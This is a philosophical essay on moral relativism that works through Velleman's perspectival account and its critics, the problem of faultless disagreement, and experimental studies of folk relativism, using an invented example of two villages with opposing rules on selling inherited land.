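Velleman's main example of a reason that depends on a community comes from Greenwich Village, his own neighbourhood in New York. People there admire widely cited scholars such as Hannah Arendt and Elizabeth Anscombe, but not widely watched television preachers. Velleman observes that communities agree so much internally about whom to admire and so little with one another. He thinks the best explanation is that people are drawn to feel as those around them do, and that this gives them real but only local reasons for admiration. The pattern would be harder to explain, he suggests, if local admiration were only evidence that scholars are admirable.

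According to Velleman, the fact that one's neighbours admire scholars is no reason to admire Arendt. The reason is that she was a widely cited scholar, and that reason is complete. "We admire scholars" describes the frame of reference within which scholarship is a reason. The frame gives the reason its force without being part of it, just as the Earth gives rocks their weight but has no weight on Earth. Adding "we admire scholars" to the reason would detract from it.

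This distinction solves a problem for the endorsement reading, which fitted badly with the reasons people in Alder would give for allowing the sale. On Velleman's account, the heir's work on the land is a reason, and it counts as one within their shared way of life. The distinction also explains how he can do without a universal rule to follow local custom. Such a rule would make "this is what we do here" everyone's reason for acting, but on his account nobody has to reason from it.

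The argument from agreement within communities and disagreement between them is weaker. Velleman considers only three possibilities: that Greenwich Village is categorically right about whom to admire, that nobody has reason to admire one person more than another, and that the reasons are relative. But scholarship, piety and courage could all be admirable everywhere, while each community notices some of them and neglects others. A drive to converge would then explain which of these qualities people notice without explaining what makes them deserve admiration.

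### Street's defence of the model from physics

Boghossian objected to modelling moral relativism on physics because a moral code, unlike a frame of reference, consists of opinions. The philosopher Sharon Street, on whose work Velleman draws, disagrees with Boghossian and argues that the model carries over to reasons. On her view, there are truths about reasons, just as there are truths about mass and the order of events in time, but they are relative to an additional parameter that people hadn't expected. People can still be mistaken about what they have reason to do, just as they can still be mistaken, under Einstein's theory, about whether dinosaurs or iPhones came first.

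The dinosaur example doesn't quite fit relativism, because dinosaurs came before iPhones in every frame of reference. Observers can differ about the order of two events only if light could not have travelled from one to the other in the time between them. Einstein's railway car is closer to the case of Alder and Birch, but a passenger with faulty clocks could still be mistaken about whether the two beams of light arrive simultaneously relative to the car. An heir could similarly be mistaken about what reasons life in Birch gives her.

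That answers the charge that under relativism anything goes. Boghossian's own objection still applies if the additional parameter is a moral code. But Velleman's parameter is a drive together with a way of life, which is mostly not an opinion about what is right, although mores do include ways of judging. His sociology therefore gives Street's model something it needs.

Her argument is hard to assess further because her paper, *How to Be a Relativist About Normativity*, does not appear to have been published. Velleman's notes listed it as forthcoming in the *Journal of the American Philosophical Association*, and other philosophers continued to cite it as forthcoming or as a manuscript.

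### Norms that hold everywhere

If everyone has to be charitable and generous in interpretation, charity and generosity look like universal norms. Velleman replies, following Street, that a norm can hold within every perspective because it holds separately in each one. He calls such norms ubiquitous. His example is the incest taboo. People who call it a human universal usually mean that it exists everywhere, not that a community without it would be violating a requirement that holds independently of any community.

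On Velleman's account, a perspective exists only where people are trying to be interpretable to each other, so no perspective could lack the norms of charity and generosity. He calls these norms "necessarily ubiquitous". He defines his relativism as the view that there are no universal norms of any kind and that no moral norms are necessarily ubiquitous. He thinks a relativist must deny all universal norms because anyone who accepted some would find it hard to explain why moral norms were not among them.

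But the difference between universal and necessarily ubiquitous norms is small. In *Morality Here and There*, Velleman classifies Kant as both a perspectivalist and a universalist. Kant thought that lying is wrong for everyone because it is forbidden from everyone's perspective, and that all agents share one practical perspective. Charity and generosity also bind each person from within her own perspective, and no perspective lacks them. This is close to the status that Kant claimed for morality. Velleman's relativism therefore depends mainly on his further denial that any moral norms have this status.

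Yet Velleman thinks it is no accident that every community has a recognisably moral way of life, even if some versions are appalling. He attributes this partly to human nature. People everywhere share attitudes, such as a dislike of pain and separation, that limit the ways of life they can converge on. He attributes the rest to coordination, which he illustrates with an example from Hume. Two people are rowing a boat, each with one oar. If either slacks off, the boat goes round in circles, so without discussing it they settle on an effort that suits them both. On a tandem bicycle, by contrast, each would be tempted to let the other do the work. Velleman thinks that communities form their ways of life more like rowers than tandem riders, so the results tend to favour mutual benefit over harm.

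A universalist might ask why a ban on pointless cruelty, if every community were bound to arrive at one, would not be a necessarily ubiquitous moral norm. Velleman answers that communities share moral themes but embody them in incompatible ways. The two rowers have equal control over the boat, but if the eldest sons of Alder control the land, they may coordinate well with each other at their sisters' expense. The need to coordinate explains why people who must cooperate benefit each other, but not why they would also consider people whose cooperation they can take for granted.

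### More and less advanced communities

Velleman surprises many relativists by saying that one community can be more advanced than another, and not just from somebody's point of view. Every way of life helps people interpret each other, but some do this better than others. He measures a community's advancement by how far its members have converged on reasons, and how well those reasons help them understand themselves as human beings.

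Sodoma (2019), in *Moral Relativism and the Possibility of Moral Progress*, argues that this standard comes from the relativist's own explanation of why local moralities are valid. If their validity depends on a function they all serve, they can serve it more or less well. In an example she takes from Velleman's earlier book *How We Get Along*, societies have tended over time to drop distinctions of gender, race and caste where they could do without them. Velleman counts this as progress because people can understand themselves and each other better when the same expectations apply to everyone. If Alder had one set of expectations for sons who inherit and another for daughters, replacing them with a single set could be progress in this sense.

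However, a way of life can be easy to understand without being fair. In a village where sons always sell and daughters never complain, everyone might know what to expect. Velleman seems to require more than this kind of conformity. Crawford (2015), in a student thesis on the book, reports a lecture in which Velleman said that Nazi soldiers acted alike but had little mutual interpretability, because they didn't understand why they or their comrades were acting that way. But whether the soldiers were confused is a historical question. Some of them may have understood themselves and each other quite well, and that would not have made their way of life any better.

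A standard that applies to every community need not bring universalism back. Sodoma contrasts Velleman's view with what Scanlon calls "parametric universalism", which applies a fixed set of moral principles to varying circumstances. Velleman's view has no such set. The people of Birch arrived at their rule by working out how to live together, and another group in the same external circumstances might have arrived at a different one. Sodoma also cites Scanlon's point that relativists need a single standpoint from which to say what people in different communities have reason to do, since they could not state their view without one. As with Harman's definition, a relativist can accept a general truth of this kind because it isn't a moral demand.

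Velleman denies that a more advanced community's way of life gives reasons to people who don't share it. What a community has reason to change depends on what it is already like, so two communities could improve equally and still differ. He also denies that a philosopher can tell by reasoning alone which communities are ahead, because people have to find out by living in them and trying to understand each other. So the people of either village can't use the standard to decide whether to change their rule about land. But the standard does make his relativism milder than most. Sodoma points out that in *How We Get Along*, where he defended a similar view, he denied that it was relativism at all.

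### When the ordinary way is brutal

Velleman claims that people justify their attitudes by showing that those attitudes are ordinary, for themselves and for those around them. He imagines a community that admires the rich. A dissenter might say that everyone admires the wrong people. Others will ask what is wrong with the rich, and his justification will fail unless his answers eventually lead to attitudes that are ordinary in the community. He can also say that he just doesn't admire the rich, but then he gives up on justifying his attitude.

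Kauppinen doubts that being ordinary justifies anything. If the ordinary way of arresting black people is brutal, the problem is that such brutality is ordinary. He thinks that doing something well means serving its purpose, or the purpose of the practice it belongs to.

As Kauppinen acknowledges, Velleman can accept this if the purpose of arrests is whatever people ordinarily want from them. If people want arrests to bring suspects safely before a court, they have a reason to condemn brutal arrests, however common. But if they ordinarily wanted arrests to intimidate, and none of their other shared attitudes counted against brutal arrests, Velleman could find no reason for them to stop making them. Kauppinen worries that, for Velleman, rational criticism must always ultimately rest on attitudes the community shares.

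Kauppinen also thinks that people address their justifications to everyone. When we say that Arendt is admirable for her insight into modern statecraft, we take that insight to be a sufficient reason for anyone to admire her, whether or not they care about such insight. We also think less of people who are unmoved by such reasons. Kauppinen quotes the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds that speakers claiming validity go beyond "the provincial standards of a merely particular community".

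He admits that this doesn't refute relativism. People could mean their reasons to apply to everyone and be wrong about that, as someone who didn't know the Earth is round might assume that "down" is the same direction everywhere. But Velleman used the ordinary practice of justification as evidence for his view. If people offer each other reasons meant for everyone, that practice no longer supports his view, and people may respond to some reasons that don't come from the drive to live together.

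### People without the drive

Velleman says that where people have no drive to live with others, nobody has reasons for anything and everything is "normatively weightless". This seems to conflict with the introduction to *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, where he insists that morality binds even people who neither fear sanctions nor want to fit in. The two claims are compatible for most rebels, since a woman who despises her neighbours' approval may still need them to understand her. But someone with no drive to live with others would have no moral reasons.

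The heir who is about to leave Birch, by contrast, has only a slight need for her neighbours to understand her. She will want to get on with people in the city, and once she lives among them, Birch will no longer be her community. Velleman does say that people must also be interpretable to themselves, as a minimal community of one. Having grown up in Birch, she may be unable to make sense of herself as someone who sold the field behind her brother's back. But if she has felt like an outsider for years, selling it might make more sense to her than asking him first.

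Kauppinen notes that Velleman makes a stronger claim elsewhere, that aiming to be interpretable is what distinguishes action from mere behaviour. Everyone who acts would then have to have the aim. Sodoma discusses David Enoch's well-known objection to theories of this type. A sceptic could say that she is happy to be a "shmagent", someone very like an agent but without the aim that defines agency. She would then need some further reason to be an agent. Velleman replies that human beings can't escape the aim of making sense, and that anyone who asks why she should try to make sense already has it. Sodoma thinks that Enoch's objection has force only if one assumes that the authority of morality couldn't depend on contingent facts about human beings.

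Even if Velleman's reply succeeds, it doesn't show that the heir is bound to Birch. Sodoma explains that in *How We Get Along* the basic aim is to make sense to oneself, and being understood by others matters only as a means to this. The heir can't give up trying to make sense to herself, but she can stop caring whether people in Birch understand her.

### How a force can permit

Nothing about gravity's pull seems to correspond to the word "may", but *Morality Here and There* suggests how Velleman could explain a mere permission. He proposes that lying is wrong for us because each of us has, from our own perspective, an overriding reason against it. Selling without asking would then be permissible for Alder if people there have, from their perspective, no overriding reason against it. The heir is like someone with a rock on level ground. Gravity still pulls the rock down, but not to either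 side, so she can roll it whichever way she likes.

This gives Alder only a weak permission, like the one both villages have for the wind turbine, because a community can lack a rule against an act it has never considered.

Explaining Alder's strong permission requires looking at the reasons of the other people involved. Velleman's theory covers reactions as well as actions. He thinks people need to know which matters generally cause offence and which they generally let pass. People in Alder let it pass when someone sells without asking. Facts that would justify the brother's resentment in Birch don't justify it in Alder, and his neighbours there would find his anger hard to understand. So Alder's permission can be strong even though nothing pulls the heir towards selling, because the shared way of life gives her brother and neighbours reasons not to reproach her. By contrast, neither village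 has a settled reaction to turbines.

The emphasis on being ordinary creates a difficulty, however. If nearly all heirs in Alder sell without asking, an heir who asks may puzzle her brother, who will wonder what she wants from him. On Velleman's theory, this gives her some reason not to ask, so the two options aren't quite equal. Velleman can reply that a community may have several ordinary ways of doing something, and that people in Alder understand an heir who asks as easily as one who doesn't. If they don't, she is still permitted to ask, as long as the reason against it isn't strong enough to make asking wrong.

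Velleman therefore has to explain what makes a reason strong enough for that, and the need to be understood doesn't seem to explain it. People in Birch can easily understand an heir who sells without asking because she wants the money, yet they think she has done something wrong. They would find it much harder to understand someone who laughed at manhole covers, but they would only think him strange.

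## Whether communities disagree, and how outsiders can judge

Suppose an heir in Alder sells a field without asking her half-brother, who was born and raised in Birch. Her neighbours say the sale is permissible, and his neighbours say it is not. Both villages are talking about the same sale and the same siblings, so it looks as if one village must be wrong. A relativist who denies this has to explain how both can be right, or why it makes no sense to ask which is right.

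### Whose standards settle the matter

Relativists differ about whose standards a moral judgment has to meet. Agent relativists use the standards of the person who acts, so a judgment about the sale is true if it fits the standards of the heir's village. Speaker relativists use the standards of the person who makes the judgment, and assessor relativists use those of whoever hears or reads the judgment and considers whether it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral relativism calls speaker relativism "appraiser relativism" and describes it as more common than agent relativism.

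The table shows how the three views evaluate the remark "This sale is permissible" when the seller has not asked her siblings.

| Seller from | Speaker from | Assessor from | Agent relativism | Speaker relativism | Assessor relativism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Birch | Alder | true | false | true |
| Alder | Alder | Birch | true | true | false |
| Birch | Alder | Alder | false | true | true |

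The speaker in the first row might be a friend of the heir who lives in Birch and takes the heir's side. An agent relativist thinks the friend is right, because Alder allows the sale. A speaker relativist thinks the friend is wrong, because Birch, the friend's own village, forbids it. For an assessor relativist, the friend's remark is true as assessed in Alder and false as assessed in Birch, and nothing more can be said about whether it is true.

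Agent relativism makes permissibility easiest for outsiders to judge. A visitor who wants to know whether a sale was permissible only has to find out where the seller lives and what people there allow. But the visitor must then accept as permissible for a stranger whatever the stranger's community allows, however terrible. A common objection to relativism is that the Holocaust was obviously wrong, whatever anyone's moral code said. Agent relativism is most vulnerable to this objection because it makes the answer depend on the perpetrators' standards. A speaker relativist can truly say that the Holocaust was wrong, but has to add that someone with the perpetrators' standards could truly call it permissible. Relativists may reply that the objection is circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a better version, which is that we have more reason to trust our judgment about such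 a case than to trust any argument for relativism.

### One act, both right and wrong

David Lyons, in *Ethical Relativism and the Problem of Incoherence* (1976), argued that some forms of relativism imply that one and the same act is both right and wrong. Applied to the heir's sale, the argument runs:

1. A moral judgment is true if it fits the standards of the speaker's community.
2. Someone in Alder says that the sale is permissible. This fits Alder's standards, so it is true.
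3. Someone in Birch says that the same sale is not permissible. This fits Birch's standards, so it is also true.
4. If it is true that the sale is permissible, then the sale is permissible. If it is true that it is not permissible, then it is not.
5. The sale therefore both is and is not permissible.

The argument does not affect agent relativism, provided each seller belongs to only one community. On that view, because the sale's only seller lives in Alder, everyone who calls it impermissible is mistaken, including her half-brother's neighbours. Speaker relativists have to find a fault in the argument.

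The usual reply is that one speaker means "permissible for Alder" and the other "not permissible for Birch", so both can be right. This removes the contradiction but also seems to remove the disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the speakers to two people in different places, one saying that the sun is shining and the other that it is not. If relativism is a reform, as Boghossian understands it, the relativist can answer that the villagers took morality to be absolute and so wrongly thought they disagreed.

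The same difficulty arises between neighbors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on relativism takes an example from Jussi Suikkanen about whether to push a man to his death to save five others. Utilitarians think pushing him is right because they want to save as many people as possible, while Kantians think it is wrong. Both groups accept that it is right by utilitarian standards and wrong by Kantian ones. If there were nothing more to rightness than this, they would have nothing left to argue about, yet philosophers have argued about such cases for decades.

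Another reply replaces "true" with "justified" in the first step. The two villages may have different evidence, so each could be justified in its opinion even though only one opinion is true. This avoids the contradiction, but a universalist can accept it too, so it gives up what was distinctive about relativism. To keep relativism distinctive, the relativist would have to say that the villages have different standards of justification and that there is no rational way to choose between those standards.

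The distinction between kinds of permission helps a little. Suppose a girl's father has expressly allowed her to go out and her grandmother has forbidden it. The permission and the prohibition don't contradict each other, because they come from different people. Alder's strong permission and Birch's prohibition can coexist in the same way. But the girl still has to decide whether she may go out, and the heir's half-brother still wants to know whether his sister wronged him.

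### Truth that depends on who is assessing

The philosophers Max Kölbel and John MacFarlane try to explain how the villagers can disagree even if neither side has made a mistake. Kölbel calls a disagreement faultless when one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither is at fault.

On one view of propositions, the proposition that it is raining can be true at noon and false at three o'clock, so people who think it at different times think the same thing, though its truth depends on the time. Relativists about truth treat moral standards similarly. When someone in Alder says that the sale is permissible and someone in Birch denies it, they disagree about a single proposition, which is true by Alder's standards and false by Birch's. The villages therefore contradict each other, which they did not do when "for Alder" and "for Birch" were part of what they said.

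In MacFarlane's version, a remark's truth depends on the assessor's standards. This blocks Lyons's argument, because no single assessor can correctly call both remarks true. An assessor in Birch should call the Alder neighbour's remark false, while an assessor in Alder should call it true. This also makes the word "faultless" somewhat misleading. A woman in Birch who thinks her opponent from Alder has said something false does find fault with him, though she can add that he was right to say it, given his standards. If he later came to share Birch's standards, he would have to take his remark back and could not defend it by saying that it had been true when he made it.

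Boghossian's objection to the endorsement reading is that anyone can accept a report about a code. Relative truth also avoids this objection. On this theory, someone with Birch's standards cannot agree that the sale is permissible, so the plain moral sentence does more than describe Alder. But the theory does not explain why people in Birch ought to live by Birch's standards.

Critics doubt that any real disagreement remains once both sides could be right, since people who disagree normally think the other side has got something wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this doubt, and Dreier shares it. If the woman in Birch believes that the people of Alder have just as good a claim to call her judgment false, she may wonder what arguing with them could achieve. She might still want them to change their standards so that they stop selling land this way, but that would give her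 a reason to argue even if the two villages were not contradicting each other.

Velleman rejects faultless disagreement. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, he says it is impossible for one person to accept a proposition and another to reject it without either being wrong. He offers relativists a way to do without faultless disagreement, though he does not argue in detail against Kölbel's or MacFarlane's theory. On his view, two communities can each be entitled to keep their moral views because the question of which is right is moot, so they do not both have to be right about the same thing.

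Velleman also suspects that the idea of faultless disagreement implicitly assumes a form of universalism. If all communities were giving different answers to a common set of moral questions, they would agree about how to think about how to live, even if they reached different conclusions. But this would not be the universalism that relativists reject, because two villages could share the question whether an heir may sell without asking even if no moral principle bound them both. Velleman may be right that communities are more foreign to one another than theories of relative truth assume, but he needs evidence from actual communities to show it.

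Velleman's view also makes some moral disagreements hard to explain. In his review of *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, Kauppinen describes a Catholic from Peru who says that abortion is always wrong and an atheist from Sweden who says that it is not. They seem to hold conflicting views about abortion, not just to be reporting what their own communities prohibit. Velleman would probably say that they contradict each other only if they belong to the same community despite their differences, and that otherwise they disagree only about what to do.

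A disagreement about what to do can be serious. Velleman compares the opposed statements of two communities to "straight ahead" and "straight back", said to pedestrians walking towards each other. Both pedestrians can follow their directions and reach the same square. But the heir and her half-brother cannot both get their way, since she wants to sell the field and he wants her to wait. This conflict explains why people from the two villages would argue about the sale even if both were speaking the truth. It explains less well why people argue about practices in distant countries that they have no hope of changing.

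### Actions that other communities lack

Velleman has another reason for thinking that communities often fail to disagree. Moral disagreement is about what people may do, so it requires some agreement about what there is to do, and he thinks communities often lack this. Some of our concepts of trees may fit the world better than others, but actions do not exist in nature for our concepts to fit. People act by carrying out a description, such as "greeting a guest" or "making an arrest", and they get most of these descriptions from those around them.

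Communities can differ even in what counts as a handshake. *Foundations for Moral Relativism* takes an example from the anthropologist Edwin Ardener, who compared English speakers with the Ibo of south-eastern Nigeria. The Ibo word usually translated as "hand" includes the arm up to just below the shoulder. English speakers see shaking hands and gripping someone's arm as two kinds of greeting, while Ibo speakers see them as cooler and warmer versions of the same one. An Ibo speaker might find the English handshake oddly restricted, as an English speaker might if someone offered only two fingers.

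The examples that matter most for morality concern untruthfulness. Russian has the word *lozh* for an out-and-out lie and another, *vranyo*, with no English equivalent. Velleman quotes Ronald Hingley, a writer on Russia, who watched a Soviet visitor tell a British host that a Russian émigré's son had gone back to Moscow, changed his name and published a book, whose exact title the visitor supplied. The host was a close friend of the family and knew that none of this was true, but he listened with a straight face, as the conventions of *vranyo* require. The teller hopes more to have his performance appreciated than to be believed, and he may half believe the story himself by the end.

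English speakers would count what the Russian words *lozh* and *vranyo* describe as lying. Velleman infers that if English speakers do not have *vranyo* as a kind of action, then Russians do not quite have lying as English speakers do. The Javanese have *étok-étok*, a sort of proper lying for which nobody needs a reason. An English speaker who objects that the Javanese ought to tell the truth may be relying on an idea of truth-telling that has no clear place among the options Javanese speakers have. To evaluate *étok-étok* properly, she would have to compare it with the other things they could say. Velleman thinks she would then be disagreeing as one Javanese person with another, so the disagreement would no longer be between communities.

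Kauppinen replies that Russians can surely mislead someone on purpose to gain an advantage, and that this is what a universalist cares about. A universal principle could forbid deceiving people for gain without mentioning lying. It would apply to some cases of *lozh* and perhaps to some of *vranyo*, whatever Russians call them. A universalist need not object to harmless tall stories. Velleman also admits that anthropologists have made practices such as *étok-étok* intelligible to outsiders. If outsiders can understand a practice, they should be able to say which features of it they object to, even if this takes some work.

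Kauppinen's reply seems right about deception, because someone who loses money to a swindler is harmed however the act is described. Velleman's argument is stronger for acts that exist only because of a practice. Suppose a community of herders graze their animals on common land and have never thought of land as something a person could own or sell. They have no view about whether heirs may sell without asking, so they neither agree nor disagree with Birch. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a modest relativism about cases like this, in which some truths are available only to people who live in a certain way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, outsiders may simply be unable to see such truths, which need not be true for one community and false for another.

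But Alder and Birch both know what it is to inherit a field, ask a brother and sell. They share the relevant actions and differ about whether people may do them, so the argument from *vranyo* does not explain how both can be right. The argument also doesn't fit Velleman's main example very well, because when he says that the Kikuyu and the Mbuti may both speak truly about female circumcision, he assumes that they are talking about one practice. For such cases he has to rely on his other claim, that reasons for action depend on a community's perspective.

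### Moral worlds that are closed to one another

Carol Rovane also thinks philosophers have put too much weight on disagreement. On her view, relativism concerns truths that nobody can accept together even though they do not contradict each other. In her example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, an Indian traditionalist believes that deferring to parents is morally obligatory, while an American individualist believes it is not. Rovane holds that each belief is true within its own ethical framework. One person cannot accept both, because she cannot exercise full autonomy and also dedicate herself to her community and its norms.

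Rovane holds that two beliefs can fail to contradict each other even though they cannot both be accepted, because not all truths stand in logical relations to one another. On her view, moral truths may belong to separate worlds, so that a truth in one neither follows from nor conflicts with anything in another. She thinks this is possible in morality but not in the natural sciences. If she is right about morality, the question of which side is right about deference cannot arise, because no single body of truths includes both answers.

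However, the example does not clearly require separate worlds. Nobody can be both a hermit and a devoted parent, but we can accept that both are good ways to live, so the truths about two lives can be combined even when the lives cannot. To show that the truths cannot be combined, Rovane has to rely on the claim that deference is obligatory in one world and not in the other. A universalist will say that this is an ordinary contradiction between two beliefs, or else a difference in what parents and children in the two places expect.

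Rovane accepts that if moral worlds are separate in this way, people in one may be unable to teach people in another or learn from them. This is hard to believe of most actual communities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, in discussing relativism generally, that people sometimes judge other societies by standards they think bind both, and sometimes conclude that another society's values are better than their own. Such people could be confused, but a relativist would have to explain the confusion. Alder and Birch are even less likely to be closed to each other, since they share a valley and intermarry, and a woman from Birch may well have persuaded her husband's relatives in Alder to start asking their siblings.

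### How people judge distant disagreements

Philosophers have often assumed that ordinary people are moral objectivists, who think that if two people give opposite answers to a moral question, at least one of them is wrong. Early experiments seemed to confirm this. In one by Shaun Nichols, two characters disagreed about whether it is all right to hit people just because you feel like it, and about 78 per cent of participants said one character was right and the other wrong.

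In *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), Sarkissian, Park and colleagues suspected that participants gave this answer because they imagined two people from their own culture. They compared the question to asking whether January is a winter month. Americans who think only of other Americans will say that anyone who denies it is mistaken, but will change their answer if someone mentions Australia.

In the first study, 223 students at Baruch College in New York each read about a man who kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive, and a man who tests a new knife by stabbing a random passer-by. A classmate thinks these acts are wrong, and a second judge thinks they are permissible. For some participants, the second judge was Sam, an ordinary student at their college. For others, he was a Mamilon, from an invented warrior tribe in the Amazon, or a Pentar, an extraterrestrial whose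 main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that at least one of the two judges must be wrong. The average rating was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar.

A study with 151 students in Singapore found a weaker version of the same pattern. The pattern also appeared among 61 students in South Carolina who considered all three judges in turn, with averages of 5.2, 4.3 and 3.7. These students could see that they were treating the judges differently, and apparently thought this was right.

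The fourth study bears most directly on the difference between agent and speaker relativism. Sarkissian and colleagues asked 118 students about the same two acts and again varied who judged them, but this time half of the students read about American offenders and half about Algerian ones. The judge's identity again made a clear difference to the answers. Where the offender came from had no overall effect, though participants were especially likely to say that someone must be wrong when the offender and both judges were American. This counts against the idea that people are agent relativists.

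The answers do not fit assessor relativism very well either. A participant who assessed both judgments by her own standards would presumably conclude that the Mamilon was mistaken, since he approves of a random stabbing. She would then agree that at least one judge must be wrong. Participants who deny this seem to be assessing each judgment by the standards of the person who made it, as a speaker relativist would.

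Participants were more willing to correct a Mamilon about facts than about morals, so they were not simply reluctant to correct strangers. In a study of 88 students at Duke University, average agreement that one side must be incorrect was 3.3 for moral disagreements with a Mamilon, such as one about robbing the Red Cross to pay for a holiday. It was 5.5 when the Mamilon believed that pasta grows on trees or that Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter. A final study, with 90 students, distinguished being incorrect from having no good reason for a belief. Participants were less inclined to say that one side must be incorrect about moral questions (2.9) than about factual ones (4.7), but more inclined to say that one side must lack a good reason (4.4 against 3.0). So they were not just excusing the Mamilon because he had seen different evidence.

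Ten years later, in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 615 adults in the United States and got similar averages of 5.8, 4.9 and 4.3. They also asked what participants had assumed about the second judge. Many did not think he had understood what happened. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' agreement that he knew the victim did not want to be harmed was 5.7 for the American, 4.5 for the Mamilon and 3.4 for the Pentar. Participants may therefore have thought the Mamilon was approving of something else, such as a ritual to which the victim had consented. In that case both judges could be right without relativism, because they would be judging different acts.

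This evidence is only correlational, and the judge's background still made a difference when Sousa and colleagues accounted for two of these assumptions, so they redesigned the experiment and ran it with another 244 adults. The child was now healthy, the passer-by was innocent and did not consent, and the second judge thought that the act was not wrong "even if Americans think it is wrong". Participants could say that only the judge who condemned the act was correct, that both judges were, or that there was no truth of the matter. When both judges were American, 82 per cent said that only one was correct. This fell to 74 per cent when the second judge was a Mamilon and to 53 per cent when he was an extraterrestrial.

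The fall from 82 to 74 per cent was not statistically significant, but with only about 80 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The researchers changed several things at once, including the form of the question, so they cannot say which change mattered. Still, the redesigned study makes it doubtful that most people become relativists about murder as soon as they think about another culture. In later studies, the researchers varied whether a harmful act seemed unjust and concluded that people treat harm as objectively wrong when they think it is unjust.

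Other research suggests that the same person may answer differently about different issues. *Folk Moral Relativism* was about stabbing and robbery, and people are more likely to be objectivists about robbery than about abortion. According to *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, a 2019 review, even in a well-known early study that reported strong objectivism, almost 30 per cent of answers on one measure and almost 50 per cent on another were non-objectivist. Moss and colleagues (2025) describe research in which people's views also vary with social distance, how controversial an issue is and how much agreement they think there is about it.

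*Implicit Metaethical Intuitions* (2021) also makes the comparison between cultures more explicit. Its task asks about two disagreements over whether we have a duty to help the needy, one within a community and one between communities. In the second, each person holds the dominant view in their own community, as in Alder and Birch. Participants count as objectivists only if they say in both cases that one person is correct and the other incorrect. This avoids counting people as objectivists merely because they had a disagreement within their own community in mind.

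The June 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that people's views are diverse, though it notes that some philosophers think the evidence shows that many or even most people accept a form of relativism. It also mentions a finding that people are more objectivist when competing than when cooperating. The heir and her half-brother might therefore insist that one of them must be wrong, while a schoolteacher explaining the valley's customs to visitors might see no conflict between the villages.

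None of this settles whether relativism is true, since ordinary people could be mistaken. But it weakens a common objection to relativism, that it implies everyone is wrong to take moral claims as absolute. People don't all take them that way, so relativists and universalists both have to explain away some of what people think.

### What an outsider can say

Suppose a woman from Birch believes that the heir in Alder has treated her half-brother badly. If "wrong" means "wrong for us" when she says it, as Velleman proposes, then her judgment is about what is wrong for people in Birch, and the heir is not one of them. Strictly, she has said that such a sale would be wrong if someone in Birch made it, and nothing about whether this heir did wrong. The problem is less obvious in Velleman's own examples because they concern general practices rather than one person's act.

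He does leave outsiders several things to say. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, he allows that Westerners have reason to abominate the Kikuyu practice of female circumcision, and that they have it because they live like Westerners. The woman from Birch can likewise condemn the sale, and refuse to buy land from anyone who sells in this way, for reasons that come from life in Birch. (Whether she ought to tolerate it is a further moral question.)

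She may also find that the people of Alder have reasons of their own to change. Velleman says that if the Kikuyu practice violates other Kikuyu mores, outsiders can state as an anthropological fact that the Kikuyu have reason to abolish it. They can also tell the Kikuyu so and point out the considerations that might move them. In Alder, the woman from Birch could argue as a local reformer would, by pointing out sales that conflict with what the villagers already accept. Her argument could guide them even though she is a stranger.

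Velleman thinks outsiders can reasonably begin a conversation in the hope of finding such reasons, without knowing beforehand that they will, as long as they accept that they may not reach common ground. He calls this humility and regards it as the main lesson of relativism. A universalist could recommend the same conversation and be equally humble about whether her own village has the right rule. But she would regard a failure to agree as a sign that someone had missed something, while Velleman would not.

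They also disagree about what makes the outsider's reasons count. Velleman insists that the Western way of life gives the Kikuyu no reason to change. Kauppinen points out that a universalist agrees. If the Kikuyu have a reason not to cut girls' genitals, it is the girls' suffering, which doesn't depend on how anyone lives in the West. If a younger sister in Alder has to leave her home after a sale, a universalist can say that her loss counts against the sale whatever her neighbours feel. For Velleman, her loss is a reason in Alder only if it has weight in the village's way of life.

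## Whose view counts as the community's own

All three readings assume that a community has members and a view. In a note to *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, Velleman says he will write as if communities were well defined and everyone belonged to exactly one, assumptions he calls false but helpful. Sodoma finds that relativists tend to picture communities as clearly bounded, isolated from one another and free of internal disagreement. When Bernard Williams introduced the idea of such a society, which he called "hypertraditional", he said it was artificial.

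The simplification leaves out people who belong to two communities, people who disagree with their neighbours and people who have no say. This matters because they may all need to know what is permissible for them.

### A woman with two villages

Suppose a woman who grew up in Alder now lives in Birch with her husband's family. Her father dies and leaves her a field in Alder, next to her brother's house. She wants to know whether she may sell the field without asking her brother.

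On the endorsement reading, it is true both that Alder's code allows the sale and that Birch's code forbids it. She can satisfy both codes by asking her brother. But if the prohibition always took priority, anyone who joined a stricter community would lose the permissions she had before. Caution also doesn't help when one community requires what another forbids. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks which value is correct for someone whose religion and nationality have opposing values about abortion, and whether a relativist has to say that abortion is both right and wrong for that person.

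On the members' reading, the two villages' rules contradict each other. If every member of Alder is permitted to sell without asking and no member of Birch is, then this woman, who belongs to both villages, both is and is not permitted to do so. Relativists could answer Lyons's argument by saying that speakers from different villages meant different things, but they can't do so here, because the members' reading uses "permitted" in the same sense for both villages. One of the two generalisations must therefore have an exception. Perhaps Alder's permission covers only members who still live there. But a moral rule about which membership takes precedence would have to bind people from both villages, and relativists want to avoid such rules.

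Harman could avoid it by asking which demands the woman herself accepts. If she intends to consult her siblings, as people in Birch do, she is bound to ask them. This answers her question, but it relies on her intentions instead of her membership. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that cases like hers might push a relativist towards subjectivism, which makes moral truth relative to each individual. Many relativists would regret that result, because they consider shared moral truth a chief advantage of their view.

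The perspectival reading has difficulty settling whom "we" refers to. At her brother's table, the "we" in "we may sell without asking" could mean the people of Alder, and at home in Birch, the "we" in "we may not" could mean her husband's family. When she is alone wondering what to do, nothing in her situation settles which group "we" means. Velleman's comparison with directions doesn't help, since a walker is only ever in one place. His definition of a community as the people you need to interact with helps a little. By that test she belongs mostly to Birch, where she spends her days, but the sale concerns her brother in Alder.

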